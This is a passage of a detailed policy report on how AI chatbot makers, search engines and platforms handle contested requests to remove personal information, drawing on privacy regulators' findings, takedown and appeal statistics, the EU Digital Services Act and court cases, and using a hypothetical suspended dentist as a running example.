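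The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises the results, published on 6 May. The regulators accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate purpose in developing ChatGPT, but found it had collected too much personal information from the web and had not given people adequate ways to access, correct and delete it. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings. By then it had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models the regulators had tested.

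Most Canadian privacy laws contain no explicit right to deletion. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the other regulators derived one from people's right to withdraw consent and from the rule that companies may keep personal information only as long as they need it. Their main objection on correction and deletion was that OpenAI gave them no figures on how often it rejects requests because it can't verify that the information is about the person asking.

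Quebec's law comes closest to a balancing test for contested requests. A person can demand that a company stop disseminating information if the dissemination causes them an injury that outweighs the public's interest in knowing it. The remedy must also do no more than is necessary to prevent further injury, so OpenAI would struggle to justify blocking Dr M.'s whole name if it could block only information about the suspension.

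The federal regulator found the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but its new measures and promises should fix the violation. It relied on what it called a pragmatic and flexible reading of federal law. It can make recommendations but, unlike the provincial regulators, cannot issue orders.

The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta have more specific statutes and did not think they could read them as flexibly. They concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the data it scraped from the web, and could not obtain it, so better filters and request forms would not be enough. They still joined in the shared recommendations and in monitoring OpenAI's promises. Quebec's regulator considered the problems with individual rights conditionally resolved, but not those with consent and retention.

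This disagreement affects the starting point for a removal request. Under the federal approach, OpenAI can lawfully run ChatGPT but has to weigh objections to particular answers. If British Columbia and Alberta are right, OpenAI never had a lawful basis for using the scraped reports about Dr M., so it is harder to justify making her win a balancing test. The public's interest in her record would be the same in all these places.

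OpenAI made seven further commitments, including on privacy notices, data exports and retention. None requires it to explain how it weighs contested requests. It will send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met the commitments, but the reports don't have to cover the process the regulators were unable to evaluate.

### What other developers publish

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asks people requesting removal to send their name, email address and as much detail as they can about Claude's answer, such as a screenshot, the prompt or any web addresses it cited. The company says it may refuse a request if keeping the information available is in the public interest. In its policy on training data and non-users, it promises to respond within one calendar month where the GDPR applies, with up to two more months for complex requests.

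Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, says people may have the right to object to Google's use of their data or to have inaccurate answers corrected. They can use a form in the Help Centre or choose "Report legal issue" in the menu below an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot. The menu is simpler than collecting links to chats, but people can use it only if they have seen the answer themselves.

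Two smaller developers describe these rights in more general terms. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, does so in its *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* (2025), and the French company Mistral AI does so in its *Privacy Policy* (2025).

| Company | How someone without an account can ask | Published basis for decisions | Position on false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Privacy Portal | Nine factors | Considers reliable evidence from the requester |
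| Anthropic | Contact the company with details of the answer | Public interest is one ground for refusal; no list of factors | Will make a reasonable effort, but correction may not be possible |
| Google (Gemini) | Help Centre form | No factors in the notice's section on objections | Accepts requests for correction |
| xAI | Privacy portal | Exemptions such as legal duties and legal claims; no balancing factors | Will make reasonable efforts, but correction may not be feasible |
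| Mistral AI | General privacy form or letter | No factors | Accepts requests for correction, but warns of technical limits on requests about training |

xAI does mention a balancing test, and people can ask for more information about it. But that test covers the company's general reliance on legitimate interests, for example to train its models. It would not tell Dr M. how xAI had weighed her interests against her patients'.

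Mistral's guidance is the least suited to someone in Dr M.'s position. *How can I exercise my GDPR rights?* describes the right to erasure as a right to delete "your account and any personal data stored by Mistral". Someone who wants to correct other data has to write from the email address linked to their account. Dr M. has no account, and her complaint concerns what the chatbot tells other people. She could still use the general form in Mistral's privacy policy, which doesn't require an account. Mistral keeps data about privacy requests for six years afterward, so a request to forget her suspension would create a new record of the suspension. Mistral also lets people download its models, and a filter on its own chatbot would not affect those copies.

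A company may decide requests carefully without publishing the factors it weighs, but Dr M. would then have to guess which arguments matter. If the company refused her request, she would find it hard to tell whether it had overlooked something. Google already publishes anonymised examples of its search delisting decisions, including refusals. Dr M. would learn more from a few similar examples about Gemini than from a general statement of her rights.

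### What the request figures leave out

OpenAI does publish totals. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) covers requests from users worldwide in 2024:

| Type of request | Received | Completed in whole or in part | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 1,633,986 | 1,633,452 | 534 |
| Deletion | 751,976 | 739,248 | 12,728 |
| Correction | 76,626 | 75,560 | 1,066 |

OpenAI completed 98.3% of deletion requests at least in part, and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. Google has delisted 51.3% of the web addresses it has decided on. OpenAI's figure doesn't separate contested removals from people closing their own accounts, so we can't conclude from it that OpenAI is more generous than Google to people like Dr M.

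Account closures probably make up most of the total. OpenAI gives "the inability to verify the account" as its example of a reason for denial, and a reviewer could hardly weigh nine factors for each of hundreds of thousands of requests at that speed. The totals could be the same whether OpenAI refused or granted 5,000 contested removals.

The correction figures are similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI told Max Schrems in 2024 that it could not correct his date of birth in ChatGPT's answers, yet it reports completing more than 75,000 correction requests that year. Many presumably concerned account details, such as an old email address.

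Because OpenAI's figures combine requests completed "in whole or in part", the company could count Dr M.'s request as completed if it blocked her phone number but kept the story about her suspension. To show how it handles contested requests, OpenAI would have to count them separately and report what it did in each case, such as blocking a name, blocking a detail or correcting an answer. The figures are also nearly two years old, and OpenAI has introduced new tools since then.

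### Undocumented balancing in Europe

Poor records are a problem well beyond AI companies. Thirty-two European data protection authorities examined how organisations handled erasure requests in 2025. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), adopted on 10 February, draws on answers from 764 controllers, 431 of them in the public sector. The authorities had contacted 7,943 controllers, which they chose in different ways, so the respondents are not a representative sample.

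Most of the controllers had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Seventeen authorities found organisations whose internal procedure for handling requests was missing, incomplete or out of date. A small organisation can perhaps manage without one, but a company whose chatbot answers questions about millions of people needs a procedure so that different reviewers treat similar requests the same way.

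The findings on balancing are more directly relevant to Dr M. More than a dozen authorities reported problems with the exceptions to the right to erasure. Some controllers applied an exception without looking at the individual case. Online newspapers and similar outlets had cited freedom of expression when refusing to delete names and photographs, without documenting any weighing of the person's interests. Some organisations could not say how many requests they had rejected.

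The newspapers may well have decided correctly. European courts usually let archives keep accurate reports, and an editor can make a sound decision without writing it down. But if the editor gives no reasons, the person who made the request can't respond to them, and a regulator has to assess the request from scratch. An AI company needs written reasons more than a newspaper does, because its claim to free-expression protection is weaker and it makes decisions about information from many publishers.

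The European Data Protection Board also found that controllers either rarely refused requests or refused more than half of them. Authorities that carried out enforcement actions considered the refusals justified overall, perhaps because some organisations can regularly rely on an exception. But the Board also warns that extremely high rejection rates may indicate unreliable assessments. Each explanation could apply to different organisations, and a company's rejection rate alone can't show which one applies to it.

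The report found that some organisations confuse erasure with closing an account, as Mistral's help page seems to do. Its mostly practical recommendations include writing down the reasons for each refusal, involving legal staff, and keeping a record of requests. Some organisations already test their employees with fake requests. An AI company could do the same with pairs of invented cases, such as two dentists with the same history but different levels of fame, to see whether its reviewers treat them alike.

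One of the report's suggestions is that a controller unsure whether to grant a request could restrict its use of the data while it decides. This could cause trouble in contested cases. For Dr M., a chatbot might stop mentioning her suspension for up to three months, the longest the GDPR normally allows for a reply. That would do little harm if she turned out to be right. But a candidate for office could file a request shortly before an election and keep an accurate story out of the chatbot's answers until after the vote, even if the company later refused.

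## What has content moderation shown about disputed removals?

Dr M. can complain if an AI company refuses her request, but probably nobody will complain if the company grants a request it should have refused. Websites, search engines and social media platforms have faced this imbalance since the late 1990s, first with copyright complaints and later with posts of every kind, so researchers have had time to study the results.

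### Why granting a request is the cheap option

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) set up a system known as notice and takedown. When a copyright holder tells a company that it hosts or links to an infringing copy, the company can avoid liability by removing the copy promptly. A company that ignores a valid notice may have to pay damages, but one that obeys a bad notice usually pays nothing, because the loss falls on the author and the readers.

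An AI company that receives a removal request faces much the same choice. Let $q$ be its estimate of the chance that the request is valid, $L$ the cost it expects if it refuses a valid request, and $c$ the cost it expects if it grants an invalid one. A company that considers only its own costs will grant the request when

$$qL > (1-q)\,c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{c}{L+c}.$$

If wrongly refusing a request costs a company €20,000 and wrongly granting one costs it €100 (both figures are invented), the company should grant any request with more than about a 0.5% chance of being valid. But if readers lose as much from a wrong removal as the person asking to be forgotten loses from a wrong refusal, the right threshold is 50%.

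The company also has little reason to find out which requests are valid. If 40% are valid, granting them all costs it an average of €60 per request, less than a lawyer would charge to read the file.

Real companies are less crude than the formula implies. Google refuses to delist nearly half of the links that Europeans ask it to remove. Courts can also lower $L$ for companies that review requests properly, as the English judge did by awarding NT2 no damages. But the formula shows why appeals matter so much, since an author who can challenge a removal raises $c$, which otherwise stays close to zero.

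### How many takedown notices are wrong?

In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested ten internet providers by posting an out-of-copyright text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli on pages they hosted. It then complained to each provider in the name of an invented copyright holder. Seven of the ten took the text down. The sample was tiny, but those seven could easily have checked that the complaint was wrong.

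The best-known large study is Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2017). They started with more than 108 million takedown requests from a six-month period in 2013. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* reports that 99.8% of these targeted Google's web search. They then examined a random sample of 1,827 requests, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*.

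According to Search Engine Land's *Columbia University researchers claim 28% of Google's URL takedown requests are invalid*, 28.4% of the takedown requests to Google raised clear questions about their validity. That figure includes the 4.2% of all requests that targeted pages without the material named in the notice. Others had formatting errors, raised possible fair use defences or pointed to sites that had closed more than a year earlier.

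The smaller figure, 4.2%, is closer to an error rate, because a badly formatted notice can still identify a real infringement. It still amounts to about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests. Both percentages describe the requests people made, not how often Google complied.

Urban and colleagues also found a high share of questionable notices in a separate random sample of 1,732 requests. Across the two samples, both people and automated systems made mistakes. The human mistakes are relevant to chatbots because most requests to remove personal information presumably come from individuals, not from software that scans the web for pirated films.

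Supporters of copyright holders criticized the study. A post on a University of Akron blog objected that the sample was small, came from one search engine and could not support conclusions about the whole system. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* makes a similar point about coverage and also objects that Google funded a study favoring more legal protection for Google.

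A random sample of 1,827 gives the 28.4% figure a margin of error of only about two percentage points, so the complaint about size is weak. The complaint about coverage is stronger. The notices are also more than a decade old, and they concern ownership, which is usually easier to establish than whether a dentist's old suspension still matters. The study shows that a removal system can receive millions of bad requests, but it gives no error rate for requests like Dr M.'s.

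### Fake copyright claims against journalists

Researchers can study copyright notices because Google sends copies to Lumen, a public database of removal requests based at Harvard University. Lumen also helped expose a fraud in which someone trying to hide a critical news article copies it onto an obscure blog, backdates the copy and tells Google that the newspaper stole the text. If Google believes the claim, it removes the newspaper's original from its results for every search, which is far more than a delisting would achieve.

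In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, identified more than 30,000 notices that appeared to belong to an organised effort of this kind. A reviewer who sees only one of these notices finds two identical texts and an earlier date on the blog, so the claim looks reasonable. The pattern becomes obvious only when someone can compare thousands of notices.

A similar trick could work on a chatbot. Suppose a dentist with a worse record than Dr M.'s pays someone to publish a fake correction saying the board suspended the wrong person, then sends it to OpenAI as evidence that ChatGPT's answer is false. An identity check wouldn't stop him, and OpenAI doesn't independently investigate disputed facts.

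Lumen would be difficult to copy for removal requests about people. Publishing Dr M.'s request would publicise her suspension again, but redacting it would remove the address of the newspaper's report, a detail that lets outsiders check whether a claim is honest. Perhaps researchers could see the full requests if they were required to keep them confidential.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

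The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which took full effect in February 2024, is meant to make removals fairer through procedural rules. Five of its articles are especially relevant.

| Article | What it requires | Who sets it in motion |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | A company that hosts users' content must tell a user why it restricted their content and how to challenge the decision | The company |
| 20 | A platform must run a free internal complaint system, and may not leave the decisions to software alone | The author, or someone whose report the platform rejected |
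| 21 | Users can take a dispute to a certified outside body; its decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage in good faith | The same people |
| 23 | A platform must suspend users who often post manifestly illegal content, and stop processing reports and complaints from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones | The platform |
| 24 | Platforms must publish figures on disputes and suspensions, and send their statements of reasons to a public database | The platform |

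The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that users can contest the rejection of their reports as well as the removal of their posts. This is fairer than hearing only the person who wants something removed.

The usefulness of the duties in Articles 17 and 24 depends on how accurately companies report their moderation. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an article about the public database, mentions that researchers found inconsistencies in the practices reported by the social network X, which claims in its statements of reasons that it moderates entirely by hand. Rights are also of little use if people can't find how to exercise them. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and made them binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook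 and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

Platforms have used Article 23 far more against manifestly unfounded complaints than against manifestly unfounded notices, which are reports that ask a platform to remove something. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, counts 1,654,304 suspensions for such complaints and 438 for such notices. YouTube accounts for 1,516,915 of the suspensions over complaints, but without YouTube the ratio is still more than 300 to one.

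The platforms define these categories differently, so the exact ratio means little. It may also be easier to suspend an account holder than to penalise a stranger who fills in a form. Still, platforms hardly ever penalise people for reporting too often, though they do penalise people for appealing too often. An AI company that threatened to penalise false removal requests would have the same difficulty, because it would first have to discover that a request was false.

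### How often do appeals succeed?

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users challenge. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed through their internal systems by February 2026. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports a higher rate for the second half of 2025, 39.1% of 45.3 million decided complaints. Rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

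In the same six months, users submitted only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

That percentage looks damning, but a platform can lose without anyone examining the post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from a dispute body in Dublin, covers April 2025 to March 2026:

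| Decision by Appeals Centre Europe | Number | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, because the platform did not send the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all Appeals Centre Europe decisions and 59% of those in which reviewers saw the content. The best evidence on wrongful removal comes from a still smaller group of nearly 600 cases about removed posts, in which the centre disagreed with the platform 52% of the time.

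Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives the centre's newest figures, for October 2025 to September 2026. The centre received 43,000 disputes in that year and overturned 74% of the decisions where it could review the content. These include decisions to leave up posts that users wanted removed, so the increase doesn't show that platforms are wrongly removing more posts. The centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two.

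*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for the Berlin dispute body User Rights, reports that 84.4% of the body's concluded proceedings went against the platform. But where User Rights needed to see restricted content, it had to decide 66% of the cases with information missing.

Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee that the platform will act, either. Eder and colleagues found that TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights had recommended in close to 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that non-binding decisions still reveal recurring mistakes and push platforms to reconsider. He runs Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an interest in making this argument, but he concedes that platforms have not acted in the vast majority of one large group of disputes about harmful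 posts.

None of these percentages is an error rate for all removals, because people with good grounds are more likely to appeal and most of those who lose internally give up. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not to remove content that someone had reported as illegal. A second look often changes the result, which is a good reason to offer one, but the figures don't measure how often a platform wrongly removes a true story at the request of the person it is about.

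### Who pays for the second opinion

The out-of-court system began with an experiment on this incentive problem. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a laboratory game that imitated content moderation, with and without an outside body to settle disputes. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the outside body made the platform's decisions more accurate under particular rules. Its decision was binding, and the person complaining paid a fee large enough to matter. If they won, the platform refunded the fee and paid the body.

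Under those rules, platforms pay for their mistakes and authors for hopeless complaints. But the final law made the decisions non-binding, to avoid handing the courts' work to private bodies, and made the users' fee nominal and optional. Competition then pushed the fee to zero. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. All eleven certified bodies are now free to users, and platforms pay whether they win or lose.

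Sullivan and colleagues work with platforms, which want lower fees, but their reasoning is sound. A platform pays the same fee for a dispute whether it was right or wrong, so it has more reason to reduce disputes than to decide them well. However, a free service helps people with good cases and little money. An AI company that set up an outside review would face the same trade-off, and would also have to decide who pays when the person who benefits is a reader.

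### ChatGPT comes under the Act

By late 2026, ChatGPT was the only chatbot covered by the DSA at its highest level. On 31 August the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights.

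*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. It lists the new duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) as risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, data access for researchers, and public reporting. None of these lets a patient or a newspaper challenge a missing answer. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, describes such settlement as a route for users of online platforms, but the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

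It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many of its answers involve no web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it remains to be seen whether the chat function will get its own designation. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a system related to search. If so, the assessment could include removals that OpenAI should have refused, since those removals affect users' freedom of information. If not, the rules might apply when ChatGPT finds the newspaper's report about Dr M. on the web but not when it answers from its weights.

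The most useful part may be approved researchers' right to request data for studying risks and judging whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could also use it to study which removal requests OpenAI grants and what kinds of information it removes.

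### A decision that nobody appealed

Some reviews begin without a complaint from the post's author. Meta created the Oversight Board, an outside body with its own members and staff, to review its decisions about posts. Meta has promised to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can reject the Board's wider recommendations.

In October 2022 a Facebook page that documented alleged war crimes against Armenians posted a video showing the recognisable faces of captured Armenian soldiers, some of them injured. Meta's rules prohibit posts that reveal the identity of prisoners of war, but Meta kept the video up behind a warning screen because it considered the video newsworthy. It then referred the decision to the Board.

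The Board checks a decision against Meta's rules and stated values and against international human rights law. Under human rights law, a restriction on speech needs a clear rule, a legitimate aim, and proof that it is necessary and proportionate to that aim. In this case the rule's aim of protecting the prisoners' safety and dignity was plainly legitimate. But the video might show the mistreatment of prisoners, and the Board concluded in 2023 that the public's interest in seeing it outweighed the risk to the men. It upheld Meta's decision to keep the video up with a warning.

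Under this method, speech stays up unless someone justifies restricting it, much as Judge Ranzoni wanted the Strasbourg court to treat news archives. For Dr M., the last step would matter most. A name block would fail it if a targeted block could protect her equally well, and a targeted block would fail it if adding her reinstatement to the answer were enough. Her right to object under the GDPR gives her a better starting position than this method does.

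The Board could consider the case only because Meta referred it. No author had lost a post, and the prisoners were in no position to file a complaint. An AI company could likewise refer removals it has granted for outside review, although a company that chooses which cases to refer can also leave out the embarrassing ones.

### Telling the publisher

A company that grants a removal request could tell the newspaper, which has a reason to object and may know things the requester left out. Google's practice of notifying publishers about delistings led to a long dispute in Sweden.

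The Swedish data protection authority audited Google's handling of delisting requests in 2017 and concluded that Google should remove a number of search results. In March 2020 it fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, for failing to meet its obligations (Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, 2020). Part of the case concerned Google's notices to publishers, which let them move a delisted page to a new address. The authority said this "puts the right to delisting out of effect" (quoted in VentureBeat).

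The authority also objected to a notice on the request form that Google might inform the website. The authority's legal adviser, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said this could discourage people from making requests.

Google replied that the notices made its decisions transparent and helped website owners challenge them, for example when a request was fraudulent. The Swedish administrative court rejected this argument. In the passage IAPP quotes, the judges reasoned that Google sent the notices only after removing the result, so the notices' purpose had "already expired". Lexology reports that an appeal court later set the fine at 50 million kronor. Sweden's highest administrative court refused to hear a further appeal.

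The judges' point about timing is unconvincing. Every appeal comes after the decision it challenges, and Google can restore a link if a publisher proves that the request was dishonest. The fake copyright claims show that such requests exist. The argument about harm is much better, because Google sent notices routinely and so exposed many honest requesters to catch a few dishonest ones.

The exposure would be worse with a chatbot. If a company told the local newspaper that its chatbot would no longer repeat the 2012 report, the editor would know at once that Dr M. had asked. As with delistings, the newspaper could then write about the request, and the chatbot might find the new story on the web. Before deciding, the company could ask the editor a neutral question, such as whether the newspaper has ever corrected the report. That would reveal less, though an editor in a small town might still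 guess who had made the request.

### The missing appellant

Appeals under the DSA depend on someone noticing a decision and caring enough to contest it. When Facebook removes a photographer's picture, she gets a message and can see that the picture is missing from her page. When a chatbot stops mentioning Dr M.'s suspension, no one has lost a post. The newspaper still has its article, the patient can't see the omission, and the bookkeeper finds out only if she asks about the case herself.

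Copyright takedowns in search results are the closest comparison to making an AI model forget someone, because Google removes a link to a page whose owner may not be its customer and may never check whether the link is still there. But that page has an owner who may notice a fall in visitors. A newspaper can't easily detect a removal from a chatbot this way, since most people who read the chatbot's answer would not have clicked through to the article anyway.

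Some of the DSA's safeguards would still work. A company can write down its reasons, have qualified people decide, and publish how many requests it grants and refuses. But it can't wait for appeals to reveal its mistakes, so it would have to reopen a sample of granted requests and have someone who hasn't seen the original decisions argue the readers' case.

Such a sample would also provide an estimate of how often AI companies wrongly grant requests, which nobody has at present. Because authors complained and reviewers looked again, outsiders know that platforms get many removals wrong. An AI company could wrongly grant 1,000 requests without receiving a complaint, and its published figures would look the same as if it had made no mistakes.

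## Who should have the final say?

Wrongful removals seldom lead to complaints, so it matters who checks an AI company's decisions and who can overrule them. In Dr M.'s case the candidates are the company, the newspaper, a data protection authority, a court and an independent panel, none of which automatically hears from her patients.

| Decision-maker | Expertise | Speed | Cost | Independence | Are absent users heard? |
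|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its own model and tools | Days to months | Low per request | Weak, because wrong refusals cost it more than wrong removals | Only if its reviewers think of them |
| Original publisher | The story and its sources | Days to weeks, if it replies | Low | Independent of the AI company, but judging its own work | Partly, through its interest in being read |
| Data protection authority | Privacy law | Months to years | Free to the requester | Strong, though its main job is privacy | Seldom |
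| Court | Evidence and conflicting rights | Often years | High | Strongest | Only if someone joins the case for them |
| Independent panel | Depends on its members | Probably weeks to months | Moderate | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Yes, if its rules give someone that job |

### The company as judge

The number of requests is the best argument for letting the company decide first. Google received 1.7 million delisting requests in less than eleven years, or about 440 a day. At ten decisions a day each, 44 judges would have to work every day of the year to keep up. An AI company can also test what its model produces and try a small remedy before a large one.

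Google was uneasy in this role. After *Google Spain*, it called weighing privacy against public information "a new and difficult challenge" and convened an Advisory Council of eight outside experts. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former German justice minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger and Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales. The council held seven consultations across Europe in the autumn of 2014 and reported in February 2015. Five of the eight members added dissents, according to *Final Report by Advisory Council to Google on „Right to be Forgotten“* (Härting, 2015).

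Wales objected to the whole arrangement, complaining that the law had "forced" a company "to become the judge of our most fundamental rights" without giving publishers a proper appeal (The Next Web, 2015). He wanted the European Parliament to add judicial oversight. The council's joint advice was milder, supporting Google's practice of telling publishers about delistings and suggesting that they be allowed to appeal (The Drum, 2015).

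Daphne Keller's *The Right Tools* (2017) is the fullest critique. Keller had been Google's lead lawyer for web search and had travelled with the council. She objects to the procedure and takes no position on whether a right to be forgotten is a good idea. The GDPR's rules are unclear, and a company that wrongly refuses a request risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, while a company that ignores an American copyright notice may risk about €137,000. Keller expects companies to delete more than the law requires, because they risk almost nothing by removing too much.

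There are several answers to this. Keller herself concedes that a good lawyer would tell a company not to expect such fines if it acts in good faith. Google refuses to remove nearly half of the links it decides on, and it told the European Data Protection Board that it follows guidance from regulators and courts. In 2015, European regulators who had reviewed search engines' refusals found the great majority justified. Balkinization (2019) agrees that companies lean towards removal but says that even academics can't tell how large the problem is overall.

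The regulators' finding covers only refusals, so it doesn't show how often search engines removed too much. The reassurance about fines depends on having good lawyers. Keller was worried about companies such as growing startups in India or Brazil, and many firms that build chatbots on someone else's model are more like those startups than like Google.

She proposes that regulators not fine a company for refusing a request in good faith. This would remove much of the imbalance, and Dr M. would lose little, because a regulator could still order the company to grant her request.

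### What the publisher can add

The local newspaper may know things that the company can't find out, such as whether the board ever corrected its findings or whether other patients have complained since. It also has its own reasons to defend access to the story. But it would make a poor final judge, because it would be ruling on its own reporting and may know nothing about the harm to Dr M. In other cases, several publishers will disagree, or the only publisher will have closed.

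The Advisory Council's idea of an appeal suits publishers better, since it gives them a hearing and leaves the decision to someone else. European regulators resisted even notifying publishers. According to Keller, they wanted Google to consult publishers only in exceptional, difficult cases, and Spain's authority fined Google €150,000 in 2016 for notifying websites about a removal. The regulators worried that notices would expose requesters, which is a good reason not to send them routinely. But a seriously contested request may be the kind of difficult case in which their guidance allows a company to consult the publisher.

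### Nine years in Canada

A regulator is independent of both the company and the newspaper, and Dr M. could complain to one without paying a lawyer. A Canadian case shows that this can work well but take a long time.

In June 2017 someone complained to Canada's federal privacy commissioner about news articles that appeared in Google searches for their name. The police had charged this person over an allegation that they had not told a sexual partner about their HIV status. Prosecutors soon stayed the charge because the public health authority was satisfied that the person posed no current risk, but most of the articles never mentioned the stay. The complainant reported losing job opportunities, and said that a landlord had invited them back to see a flat, then punched them and sent them down a flight of stairs.

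Google first disputed the commissioner's power to investigate, arguing that its search engine handled personal information only for journalism. The Federal Court rejected this argument in 2021, and an appeal court agreed in 2023 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner finds that Canadians have a right to have information de-listed*, 2025).

The result came in August 2025, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation and recommendations concerning Google search engine service’s compliance with its obligations* (2025). Federal law lets a company disclose personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The office applied this general clause by asking whether showing the articles in a search for the person's name causes or is likely to cause significant harm and, if so, whether that harm outweighs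 the public's interest in finding them that way.

It listed seven factors for the second question. Five resemble the European regulators' criteria: public role, working or private life, age at the time, accuracy and time elapsed. The other two are whether a criminal charge led to a conviction (or a court stopped the case only because of delay), and whether the person's name is necessary to a current public debate.

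Almost all the factors favoured the complainant, and the office recommended delisting. It considered asking Google to rank the articles lower instead, but thought that people who found them on a later page could still do serious harm. Dr M. would have a harder case because the reports concern her work, though she might pass the first test, since lost business counts as significant harm under the office's definition.

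The commissioner's procedure partly addresses another of Keller's criticisms. She argues that regulators treat these disputes as being between the requester and the company, usually in confidence, with the author and readers absent. Regulators employ privacy specialists, and no publicly funded "Information Rights Agency" argues the other side. The Canadian office invited the media organisations that had published the articles, though several refused to take part. Readers had no representative of their own, but one organisation made their case, arguing that the public needs complete search results and that a private person might later take on a public role. The office replied that it had to judge the facts as they stood, and that Google's results were not an archive because Google already removes or demotes links for other reasons.

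The legal basis is more doubtful. The Centre for Free Expression (2026) notes that Canada has no explicit statutory right like the one in Article 17 of the GDPR. Sookman (2025) objects that the "appropriate purposes" clause in effect lets the regulator override the law's more specific provisions, so companies can't predict what it will allow. Courts often work out what vague clauses mean, but a regulator that derives a new right from one should expect a challenge.

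Google refused to delist the articles, saying courts should first decide whether the right exists and is compatible with freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The commissioner can't issue binding orders, and on 28 August 2026 he announced an application to the Federal Court, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court in connection with search engine* (2026). The Canadian Press reports that he also asked the court to make Google remove related text from its AI Mode if necessary, so the case may produce an early ruling on whether a delisting extends to AI answers.

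Google can reasonably want a court to define a new right. But more than nine years after the complaint, Google had lost nothing by waiting, and the complainant still had no enforceable decision.

### The fine Italy had no power to impose

European regulators can issue binding orders, but the regulator that receives a complaint may not have the authority to decide it. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had started training its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis.

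OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) accepted the first, which concerned the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, and annulled the decision without examining the other nine. Under this rule, a company that operates across the EU normally answers to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment.

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. The Garante opened its case in January 2024, and the judge accepted that this was lawful. On 15 February, Ireland's authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The Garante then sent the Irish authority its material on continuing violations but kept handling those it considered complete by that date.

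The judge found no legal basis for this split. She reasoned that if an authority's power depended on whether a violation was continuing, a court would have to examine the merits to determine who could decide them. The proper test was whether the Garante had reached a final decision before the Irish establishment was recognised. Its decision came about nine months after that recognition.

The court did not address whether OpenAI broke the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. But according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled order had been Europe's only final enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

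The same article notes that regulators have achieved a lot without fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training, and age checks. Such pressure can improve a company's procedures for everyone, but it is less useful for deciding whether an answer should mention one dentist's suspension.

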